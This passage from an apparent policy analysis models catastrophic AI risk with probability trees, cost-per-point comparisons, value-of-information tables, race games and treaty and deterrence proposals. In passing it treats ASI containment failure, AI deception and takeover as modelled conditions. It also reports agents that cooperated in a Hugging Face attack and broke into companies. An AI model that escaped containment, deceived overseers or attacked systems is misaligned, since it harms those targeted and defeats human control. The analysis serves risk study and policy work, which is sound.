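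Baum and colleagues gave Goertzel's view of deception a weight of 0.9, which is now out of date. They chose it partly because the AIs of 2017 were nowhere near able to outwit people. The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both men. The agents' misbehaviour was visible, as Goertzel would expect, but OpenAI failed to stop them in time. Equal weights on containment would raise the total only from 25% to 27%.

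The order of averaging also matters. With equal weights on all three conditions, averaging each condition and then multiplying gives 26%, while multiplying each man's numbers first and then averaging the results gives 31%. The first method assumes that Bostrom being right about one condition doesn't make him more or less likely to be right about the others, and the second assumes that one of the two men is right about everything. The truth is probably in between, and an analyst who reports a single average should say which method produced it.

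Bostrom has favoured physically isolating an ASI project, while Goertzel thinks an AI would learn better values through contact with people. Suppose isolation cuts the chance that containment fails from 0.5 to 0.3, but raises the chance of unsafe goals from 0.4 to 0.6. The product falls from 0.20 to 0.18, so isolation reduces the risk slightly. If the chance of unsafe goals rises to 0.7 instead, the product is 0.21 and isolation increases the risk. An analyst asked about isolation should therefore study how it affects an AI's training as well as how well it prevents escape.

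### Newer quantitative models

Quantitative work on AI risk has advanced most where there are repeated events to count. Murray and colleagues model the damage from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. If 100 groups each make 5 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success does $3 million of damage, the expected damage is 100 × 5 × 0.02 × $3 million = $30 million a year. If AI doubled both the attempts and the success rate, the expected damage would be $120 million a year. Experts estimate how much an AI model's score on hacking tests should change each quantity.

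Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover loss of control too, but they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. It would be harder to apply to ASI because there is no yearly number of attempts to start from. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a similar model from insurance that combines how often events occur with the size of each loss. This model suits rogue agents that break into companies, but not human extinction, which can happen only once and so has no claims history.

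Another approach uses Bayesian networks, which are like influence diagrams without the decisions. They can represent how one event changes the probability of another. Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal to use them to decide when a risk has crossed a government's threshold. But a standard Bayesian network cannot contain a loop such as recursive self-improvement, so an analyst would have to draw a separate copy of the network for each generation of AI and estimate many more probabilities.

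Jackson and colleagues also criticise most current models for assuming that their parameters are independent. This assumption can make the estimated risk too low, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose the chance that someone builds an ASI is 0.5, the chance that containment fails is 0.4 and the chance of unsafe goals is 0.3. If these are independent, the risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6%. Now suppose the developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If it is careful, the chance that containment fails is 0.2 and the chance of unsafe goals is 0.1. If it is careless, they are 0.6 and 0.5. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.3, but the risk is now 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5) / 2 = 8%, because carelessness makes both failures more likely at the same time.

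Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, argue that fault trees and event trees may be too simple on their own, because a catastrophe could involve interactions among technical, economic and political events. They recommend combining several techniques. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps sudden and gradual loss of control separately and without numbers. Gradual loss fits ASI-PATH poorly because Barrett and Baum built the model around an ASI that seizes control.

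None of these newer models provides well-supported probabilities for all six of ASI-PATH's conditions, so an analyst comparing options today has to use rough numbers and check how much the answer depends on them.

### Comparing three measures

Suppose a government is considering three measures and wants to know which reduce the risk most cheaply. This invented example uses three conditions instead of six to keep the arithmetic short. The chance that a developer builds an ASI is 0.5, the chance that containment then fails is 0.4, and the chance that the ASI's goals are unsafe is 0.3. The risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%.

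Each measure changes one of the three numbers:

- Licensing lowers the chance that a developer builds an ASI from 0.5 to 0.4 and costs $6 billion.
- Containment rules lower the chance that containment fails from 0.4 to 0.3 and cost $1 billion.
- Safety research lowers the chance of unsafe goals from 0.3 to 0.2 and costs $4 billion.

| Measure on its own | Calculation | Remaining risk | Reduction | Cost per point |
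|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 4.8% | 1.2 points | $5 billion |
| Containment rules | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 4.5% | 1.5 points | $0.67 billion |
| Safety research | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 4.0% | 2.0 points | $2 billion |

Each measure lowers its own number by 0.1, but lowering 0.3 to 0.2 removes a third of the risk, while lowering 0.5 to 0.4 removes only a fifth.

The three reductions add up to 4.7 points, but if the government adopted all three measures, the risk would fall by only 3.6 points, to 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 2.4%. The sum counts some catastrophes twice, because licensing might prevent a disaster that safe goals would have prevented anyway.

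This changes the case for licensing. If the government starts with the cheapest measure per point and adds the others in turn, the results are:

| Measure added | Risk before | Risk after | Reduction | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment rules | 6.0% | 4.5% | 1.5 points | $0.67 billion |
| Safety research | 4.5% | 3.0% | 1.5 points | $2.67 billion |
| Licensing | 3.0% | 2.4% | 0.6 points | $10 billion |

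Licensing removes a fifth of whatever risk remains, which is 1.2 points when the risk is 6% but only 0.6 points when it is 3%. It costs $6 billion either way, so the cost per point doubles from $5 billion to $10 billion. A report that described licensing as costing "$5 billion per point" would mislead a government that had already adopted the other two.

An analyst should therefore compare combinations of measures as well as individual ones. With $6 billion, the government could fund licensing and reduce the risk to 4.8%, or fund the other two measures, reduce it to 3.0% and have $1 billion left. The example assumes that no other government or company reacts to the choice.

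### What it is worth to learn the true risk

The value of information is how much a decision maker's expected result improves if they learn something before choosing. Barrett and Baum recommend calculating it for perfect information, because this sets an upper limit on what research could be worth.

In a second invented example, the risk of catastrophe is either 1% or 9%, and the two are equally likely. A safety measure costs 2 units and halves the risk. A government counts the catastrophe as a loss of 100 units. Its expected losses, including the cost of the measure, are:

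| Government's choice | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 9% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Take the measure | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Learn the risk, then choose | 1 (do nothing) | 6.5 (take the measure) | 3.75 |

Without further information, the government should take the measure, because its average loss would be 4.5 with the measure and 5 without it. If it could learn the true risk first, it would skip the measure when the risk was 1%, which would lower its average loss to 3.75. The information is therefore worth 4.5 − 3.75 = 0.75 units.

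A firm counts the same catastrophe as a loss of only 20 units, perhaps because most of the harm would fall on other people:

| Firm's choice | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 9% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Take the measure | 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 | 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Learn the risk, then choose | 0.2 (do nothing) | 1.8 (do nothing) | 1 |

The firm would do nothing whether the risk was 1% or 9%, so the information is worth 1 − 1 = 0 to it. Doing nothing is rational because halving the risk is worth at least 2 units to the firm only if the risk is at least 20%, and neither possible answer is that high. The government's threshold is 4%, so it would act if the risk was 9% but not if it was 1%.

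This is a reason for governments to pay for evaluations instead of leaving them to developers. Developers have the records, but the results may be worth far more to governments.

Real evaluations are imperfect. Suppose a test identifies the true risk correctly 80% of the time. If it indicates the higher risk, the government's estimate becomes 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 1% = 7.4%, and it should take the measure, for an expected loss of 2 + 3.7 = 5.7. If the test indicates the lower risk, the estimate becomes 2.6%, and the government should do nothing, for an expected loss of 2.6. The average is 4.15, compared with 4.5 without the test, so the test is worth 0.35 units, less than half the value of perfect information. A test that was right less than 62.5% of the time would be worth nothing, because the government would take the measure whatever the result.

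Great concern about a catastrophe can also make information about its probability worthless. A government that counted the loss as more than 400 units would take the measure even if it knew the risk was only 1%. It would have no reason to pay to learn the actual risk, unless the answer affected some other choice.

### Avoiding a price for extinction

The value of information depends on how bad the decision maker thinks the catastrophe would be. This is a serious difficulty for human extinction, because Barrett and Baum found published values for preventing it that ranged from $600 trillion to infinity. At $600 trillion, one percentage point of risk is worth $6 trillion, so even licensing at $10 billion per point would be worth 600 times its cost. If the value is infinite, any reduction in risk justifies any expense, and the calculation can't rank the options.

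Cost-effectiveness analysis doesn't require a price for extinction, because the analyst fixes a goal and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. If the government in the first example wants to reduce the risk to 3%, the cheapest way is to combine containment rules with safety research, for $5 billion. Licensing with containment rules would only reduce the risk to 3.6%, and licensing with safety research would only reduce it to 3.2%. If the goal is 2.5%, the government needs all three measures, which cost $11 billion.

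An analyst can value information in the same way. Suppose a government can fund only one of two research programmes. One would cut the risk by 2 points and the other would do nothing, but nobody knows which is which. Choosing at random would cut the risk by 1 point on average. Learning which programme works before choosing would cut it by 2 points, so the information is worth a 1-point reduction in risk.

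Cost-effectiveness analysis can make it easier to decide how much to spend in total, though it does not settle the question. Paying $10 billion to reduce the risk by one percentage point is worthwhile if avoiding the catastrophe for certain would be worth at least $1 trillion ($10 billion ÷ 0.01). At $10 million per life, that is the value of preventing 100,000 deaths. A finance minister who would never agree on a price for extinction may still readily agree that it is worse than 100,000 deaths.

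The answer also depends on which drawbacks of each option the analyst counts. Barrett and Baum compare safety research with a worldwide ban on developing ASI. The ban might reduce the risk more, but it would require enforcement and deprive people of the benefits of ASI and related kinds of AI. An analyst who counts only government spending would greatly underestimate the ban's drawbacks.

### Are the numbers just guesswork?

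Many of the numbers in these risk models are guesses, and the critics have a good case. Actuaries can check a flood model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check a model of catastrophic AI risk this way. The catastrophes have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. They also warn that small changes in weak assumptions can produce very different results. A precise figure might then make a guess seem more reliable than it is.

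Decisions made without numbers still involve guesswork, though. A government that chooses licensing over safety research has implicitly judged that licensing does more for the money. Writing the judgement down lets other people challenge it. A rough number is enough if no plausible value would change the decision, as with the flood barrier.

A sensitivity test checks this by changing one assumption at a time. Applying it to Baum and colleagues' numbers shows which of the three disputes affects the total risk most. The table gives the total risk if one man is entirely right about one condition and the other two keep their weighted values.

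| Disputed condition | If Goertzel is right | If Bostrom is right |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 25% | 30% |
| People fail to make the goals safe | 18% | 42% |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 14% | 27% |

In this model, research into whether people can make an AI's goals safe would narrow the range most. The dispute over deception matters least only because Baum and colleagues assumed that it changed the chance of containment failure by just 10 percentage points. A reader who finds that assumption implausible can change the number.

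The ranking of options can be much more reliable than the estimate of the risk. In the example with three measures, suppose the chance that a developer builds an ASI is 0.05 instead of 0.5, and licensing still removes a fifth of it. The risk falls from 6% to 0.6% and every measure costs ten times as much per point of risk removed, but their order stays the same. With the original figures, licensing would have to cut the chance of an ASI from 0.5 to 0.25, instead of to 0.4, to match safety research on cost per point. Containment rules would match safety research even if they cut the chance of failure only from 0.4 to about 0.37. An analyst can therefore defend the order without precise probabilities if they are reasonably confident that licensing would achieve less than its limit and containment rules more than theirs.

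Another reply is to look for options that do well under rival views. Suppose some experts think that containment rules would be useless against a superintelligence, while others think that safety research would come too late. The government is choosing between licensing for $6 billion and the other two measures for $5 billion:

| View | Risk with licensing | Risk with containment rules and safety research |
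|---|---|---|
| Both of the cheaper measures work | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Only containment rules work | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Only safety research works | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Neither works | 4.8% | 6.0% |

The cheaper package is better unless both of its measures fail. The government has to consider how likely it is that both groups of experts are right, but it does not have to decide which group is right. The fourth view is not absurd, and someone who holds it has a good reason to prefer licensing. Averaging the experts' views would have hidden that reason.

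Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest running several models with different structures. Two models might disagree widely about the expected damage yet rank the same measures in the same order. That agreement would be useful evidence for choosing among the measures, though weaker if both models shared a mistaken assumption, such as independence. It would not be enough to show that a risk is below a legal limit. Models that cover only some scenarios tend to underestimate the total risk, so a regulator enforcing a limit needs a cautious upper estimate.

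Neither reply helps with a danger that nobody has put in the model, such as the cooperation among OpenAI's agents in July. After every serious incident, the analyst should check whether the tree includes that sequence of events and add a branch if it doesn't.

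## Analysing choices that depend on what others choose

In the earlier comparison of three measures, licensing cut the chance that a developer builds an ASI from 0.5 to 0.4 at a cost of $6 billion, assuming nobody reacted. If some of the restricted work instead moves abroad and the chance falls only to 0.48, the risk of catastrophe drops from 6% to 5.76%. That is a reduction of 0.24 percentage points instead of 1.2, so each point costs $25 billion instead of $5 billion.

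Reactions can also help, for instance if one firm's pause persuades a rival to pause too. A model with only one decision maker misses both effects because it assigns the rival's behaviour the same probability whatever the decision maker does.

### A race between two firms

Game theory deals with choices that affect one another. An actor's best response is the choice that gives it the best result, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which every actor is making a best response, so no actor gains by changing its choice alone.

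In an invented game, two firms each decide whether to pause or race. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if both pause, 6% if one races and 10% if both race. If both make the same choice, each gets a prize of 5. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Each firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. A lone racer's expected payoff is therefore 10 − (0.06 × 100) = 4.

| | B pauses | B races |
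|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3 each | A gets −6, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets −6 | −5 each |

If A expects B to pause, racing gives A 4 and pausing gives it 3. If A expects B to race, racing gives it −5 and pausing −6. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, whose payoffs are the same. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get −5 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

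An analyst who held B's behaviour fixed would correctly tell A that pausing cuts the risk by four points. But A would still lose by pausing, and an agreement binding both firms would cut the risk by eight points.

Racing always brings a firm 5 more in prize money. Here it also adds 4 points of risk, which cost the firm 4, so the firm still gains 1 overall. A firm in this game will race whenever its own racing adds less than 5 points of risk. Analysts should try to estimate that added risk, although public arguments are mostly about the total risk.

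Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, says that no quantitative model can estimate the probability of an AI takeover. His own guess is that building AI as fast as possible would make it roughly 50%. Suppose the risk were 50% with two racers, 30% with one and 10% with none. Each firm that raced would add 20 percentage points, and both firms would pause without any rule. Firms that race anyway may believe the added risk is much smaller, value the prize more highly, or count less of the harm. A firm that counted a catastrophe as a loss of only 20 would gain 4.2 from racing, rather than 1.

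### How large a penalty has to be

A fine changes the result if its size multiplied by the chance of detection is more than the 1 unit a firm gains by racing.

| Chance of detection | The fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 1.25 |

Outside evaluators raise the chance of detection and governments set the fine, so each needs to know the other's measure to judge what its own will achieve. In this game, a fine of 2 has no effect if evaluators catch only 20% of violations, and excellent access for evaluators has no effect if the fine is zero.

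Real fines look far too small. If the catastrophe would wipe out a firm worth $2 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its listing, then each unit in the game is worth $20 billion. Even with an 80% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $25 billion. The EU's maximum for a developer with $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion, and New York's is $3 million. The game's numbers are invented, but they would have to be wrong by more than a factor of ten for the EU's maximum to be enough.

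Other penalties, such as prison, might work better, because an executive can't treat a prison term as a business expense. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year term for anyone who develops superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. However, prosecutors would have to prove that a particular system counted as superintelligence.

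The same article describes a federal bill that Anthropic is promoting and that relies on stopping a model's release. Evaluators who found an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A federal judge could then block the release.

The power to stop a project may prevent harm without deterring anyone from racing. Suppose a firm caught racing only has to return to the pause, which gives it a payoff of 3. If it isn't caught, it gets 4, so it loses nothing by trying. If it instead had to delete the model and give up its whole prize, it would get −2 when caught, and racing against a firm that had paused would stop being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeded about 17%.

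### When verification is enough

Now suppose a single racer creates a risk of 8% instead of 6%, perhaps because one careless firm can do most of the damage.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3 each | A gets −8, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets −8 | −5 each |

The best response to a pause is now to pause. The best response to racing is still to race, so there are two equilibria, and the firms could get stuck in the bad one. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If q is the probability that B pauses, A should pause when:

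3q − 8(1 − q) > 2q − 5(1 − q)

This simplifies to q > 0.75. A firm that is more than 75% sure of the other will pause, and no fine is necessary.

Suppose A is 60% sure that B is pausing, so A plans to race. An evaluator inside B then reports that B has paused, and reports like this are right 90% of the time. A's confidence rises to (0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 93%, so A pauses. B needs similar evidence about A, so evaluators at only one of the firms may not be enough.

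A firm can also pause first. In the assurance game, if A pauses and B can see that it has, B does better by pausing too. In the prisoner's dilemma, B does better by racing, which leaves A with −6. Which game the firms are in depends on whether a lone racer's risk is above 7%, and nobody can measure the risk that precisely. Reasonable executives could therefore disagree about whether pausing first is wise, even if they agree on nearly everything else.

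Repetition makes cooperation easier. Suppose the firms play the prisoner's dilemma again with every generation of models, and each promises to pause until the other breaks the agreement, then race forever. A firm that breaks it gains 1 now and loses 8 in every later round. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one in nine. But a firm may expect recursive self-improvement to give it an unbeatable lead, which would leave no later rounds in which the other firm could punish it.

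### *Racing to the Precipice*

Firms can also cut corners by degrees. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Their assumptions are:

- There are n teams. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1.
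- The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety costs speed.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if someone else wins safely and 0 in a disaster.

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. A higher μ means skill matters more in the race relative to cutting corners.

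The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. If they know nobody's capability, not even their own, each chooses:

s = μ / (ne), up to a maximum of 1

A little extra safety helps a team only if it wins, which happens 1/n of the time. But each extra unit of safety also lowers the team's chance of winning by 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The two effects balance when 1/n = es/μ, which gives the formula.

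If every team knows every capability, the result depends on Δ, the gap between the leader and the runner-up:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety below s − Δ. It will do so only if the gamble is worth more to it than the 1 − e share it gets if the leader wins safely. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its safety is at most Δ/e, which is close to zero when its lead, Δ, is small.

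If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk.

The formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | All capabilities known (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk, as most people would expect. Surprisingly, so does information about where the teams stand in the race. Teams without this information choose a moderate level of safety, while teams that know they are in a close race give up nearly all of theirs.

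This is consistent with the case for verification, because verification provides a different kind of information. In the assurance game, a firm learns what its rival is doing, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* a team learns how far ahead its rival is, and the teams have no way to agree on a pause. So an evaluator who confirms that a firm has kept a safety promise is probably helping, but publishing a ranking of the firms' unreleased models could make the race more dangerous.

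The model is simplified. It has one race, one winner and no bargaining, and it assumes that all safety work slows a team down. But some safety work also makes an AI model more useful, and firms would do that work even in a close race.

### Methods for larger problems

Firms can endanger one another even if they are not racing. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal (2003) study this in *Interdependent Security*, using airline baggage as an example. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags, but a bomb can still arrive in a bag transferred from a less careful airline.

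In their model, an actor pays c for protection, which removes its chance p of causing itself a loss L. If the other actor is unprotected, it also has a chance q of causing the first actor the same loss. Protection is worth pL if the other actor is protected, but only pL(1 − q) if it isn't, because the other actor may still cause the loss.

Suppose L is 100, p is 20%, q is 50% and protection costs 15. Protection is worth 20 to each firm if the other firm has it and 10 if not, so either both firms will buy it or neither will. A government could pay one firm slightly more than 5 to buy protection first, and the other would follow without a subsidy. This analysis suits problems like the theft of model weights, where thieves who fail at a careful developer can steal a similar model from a careless one.

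Multi-agent influence diagrams extend the diagrams used in ASI-PATH by assigning each decision and each payoff to a particular actor. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Daphne Koller and Brian Milch, 2003) introduced them and showed how to work out which decisions depend on which others. For example, if a government can set its fine without predicting the evaluators' choices, the analyst can solve the government's decision separately, but if each depends on the other, the analyst has to solve them together.

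Both methods usually require the analyst to know everyone's payoffs, but adversarial risk analysis doesn't. It is designed for one decision maker, who puts probabilities on what the others want and believe, works out what they would do in each case and then chooses. David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks set it out in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009).

For example, suppose one firm has paused and a government wants the other to do the same. The government thinks the second firm's gain from racing is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4. An expected penalty of 1 leaves a 75% chance that the firm races, so the risk of catastrophe is 2% + (0.75 × 4%) = 5%. An expected penalty of 3 reduces the risk to 3%. The government can compare this reduction with the cost of enforcement without claiming to know the firm's exact gain from racing.

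| Method | What it adds | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| A small game, like the race | Shows why actors get stuck | Two or three similar actors with clear options |
| *Racing to the Precipice* | Degrees of caution, and what teams know about capability | A close race with one likely winner |
| Interdependent security | Harm that spreads from careless actors | Theft, rogue agents and shared weaknesses |
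| Multi-agent influence diagram | Who knows what, and when | Several kinds of actor, such as firms, evaluators and regulators |
| Adversarial risk analysis | Uncertainty about what others want | One client facing actors it does not understand well |

Most analysts should start with a small game. If changing its payoffs slightly reverses the advice, a larger diagram with the same payoffs won't make the advice more reliable.

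### Agreements between states

No government can fine the United States or China for racing, so an agreement between them has to be one that both would rather keep. This is possible in the assurance game if each can see what the other is doing. Governments may be closer to that game than firms are, because they count harm to their whole population. But winning the race could also give a state military dominance, which would increase the temptation to race.

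The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. Members would also prohibit research that brings ASI closer, and would have to register and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

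The limit is very low so that a secret cluster of that size could not do much. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues concede that better training methods could undermine the treaty and that the political will for it did not exist. Another plan, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years.

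Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how inspectors might verify limits on training:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that inspectors know where they are.
2. The chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training.
3. The owner keeps records of each training run.
4. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and rerun small parts of the training to check that the records explain the snapshots.

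Nobody has run such a system internationally, and it would not detect a researcher who discovered a better algorithm. But the inspections would not have to be perfect. Suppose each state is 60% confident that the other will comply, and inspectors never raise false alarms. If inspectors would catch more than half of secret projects, then each state's confidence rises above the 75% needed in the assurance game when they find nothing.

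The history of arms control supports the emphasis on inspection. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme in violation of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system of inspections. Inspectors also have to catch violations early enough for others to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. An AI treaty would need a similar margin, which would shrink as algorithms improved.

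A national ban is simpler but binds only one country. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. If the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, an American ban would leave the United States pausing alone. If they are in an assurance game, the ban could be the visible first step that China needs to pause too.

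Amodei opposes even a pause, arguing that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on what other countries do, so thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. This is a useful question to ask any decision maker. Someone who answers yes needs verification and a willing partner. Verification won't change the mind of someone who answers no, because they disagree about the payoffs.

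The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei has praised the incident-reporting channel but insists that the United States keep its export controls.

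A hotline could help each government distinguish an escaped agent from a deliberate attack, though it would not verify a pause. It could also change what the governments believe about the game: if shared incident reports convinced both that a lone racer's risk was 8% rather than 6%, neither would need the threat of punishment to pause. But an honest report also reveals to a rival what a country's systems can do and where their security is weak.

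### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes that states rely on the threat of sabotage instead of trust. If a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and ultimately perhaps by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they recommend that states build data centres far from cities and explain in advance how they would escalate.

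In the race game, sabotage works like the order to delete a model, because it takes away the racer's prize. But the threat of sabotage has to be credible. Suppose one state races and a second state can attack to restore an equal pace, which is worth 3 to the second state. The attack could start a war, which would lower that payoff by 100. If the second state raced too, it would get −5, so attacking is better only if the chance of war is below 8%. At 10%, attacking is worth −7, and the second state would race instead. If the first state has nuclear weapons, it could reasonably doubt that the second would attack.

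In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states may miss a rival's progress, or attack the rival because of a false alarm. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack, which supports his argument because a foreign intelligence agency would usually know even less. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis says that a bid for dominance is too vague a trigger and that states may recognise one too late. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raise concerns about escalation.

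Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence does not require perfect information. This is true, as the inspection example shows. Huge data centres are hard to hide, and AI companies are fairly easy to spy on. But under deterrence a false alarm could lead to an attack, rather than the argument it would cause under a treaty. Sabotaging a commercial data centre could also shut down thousands of unrelated businesses that rely on it. The threat of sabotage may be useful as a last resort for states without a treaty, but the same monitoring would do more good if it supported one.

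### Did rivals follow the pauses of 2026?

Rivals copied the easy promises but not the more burdensome delays. Altman immediately matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, though the access that followed was narrower. Six companies then promised outside checks in the White House Accord.

OpenAI paused its most capable models in September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same week. Anthropic delayed training two months later, and Amodei did not present the delay as a response to OpenAI's pause. On the day he announced it, OpenAI published an essay on common limits that included no matching delay. Both firms kept releasing frontier models and said they meant to slow the work, not stop it, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report.

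The prisoner's dilemma predicts this, but an assurance game would look the same if the firms did not trust one another. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports both readings. The company complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, which fits an assurance game. It also complains that the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, which fits the prisoner's dilemma. A firm that intended to race would have reason to make the same complaints, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it could verify a rival's pause.

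In both games a lone pauser always does worst, so neither explains why the firms paused at all. Most likely, they paused because such short pauses cost much less than giving up the prize. Some pauses probably also paid for themselves, because a model that breaks into other companies is bad for business. A six-week delay therefore has different payoffs from a two-year one, and an analyst should estimate them separately.

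Employees at the leading labs seem to see the longer-term problem as a race that no company or country can quit on its own. In the July statement on pacing AI development, 1,224 of them said that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed the statement. The signatories did not call for an immediate slowdown, which made the statement easier to sign but also meant that endorsing it committed the companies to very little.

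A better test will come in January. Suppose METR confirms then that Anthropic has still not started its delayed run. If OpenAI then holds back a comparable run, that would suggest lack of information was the main obstacle. If OpenAI goes ahead, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a more likely explanation, although OpenAI might just be on a different schedule.

### What the firms' proposed rules would change

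Amodei has moved towards rules that apply earlier in development. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block the deployment of dangerous models. By November, he also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successors. The wait would apply only if the new model were much more capable, and a qualified agency could extend it, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

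Such a rule would make racing less rewarding. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone racer's prize is 10. If a rule shifts more than 1 unit of that prize to the firm that pauses, firms no longer gain by racing. Nobody then needs to be fined for racing, as long as everyone obeys the waiting period.

Whether 60 to 90 days is enough depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose a firm that races gains a 90-day lead, and this lead accounts for the 5 extra units it gets compared with when the firms keep an equal pace. Suppose also that each day of lead is worth the same amount.

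| Effect of the new model on research speed | Progress lost to a 60 to 90 day wait | Prize shifted to the pausing firm | Does racing still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 10 to 15 days | 0.6 to 0.8 | Yes |
| Twice as fast | 30 to 45 days | 1.7 to 2.5 | No |

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would shift less than 0.4 units, even for a model that doubled the speed of research. If rivals didn't adopt the wait, all of that would come from Anthropic's own prize. The company may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

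Firms could avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counts as "much more capable", or by describing capabilities research as safety work. thezvi worries that less careful companies could also satisfy a requirement for risk reports without revealing much. An agency would need evaluators inside the firms to catch this, so the waiting period does not remove the need for detection.

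Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes limits on capability. On 22 November he suggested that developers agree not to pass certain thresholds until they can monitor their models well enough. The main measure would be perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next token, or small unit of text. Lower is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives the company's own figures for log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its code:

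| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.80 | Sharp gains in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Consistently solving long-standing open problems in mathematics |

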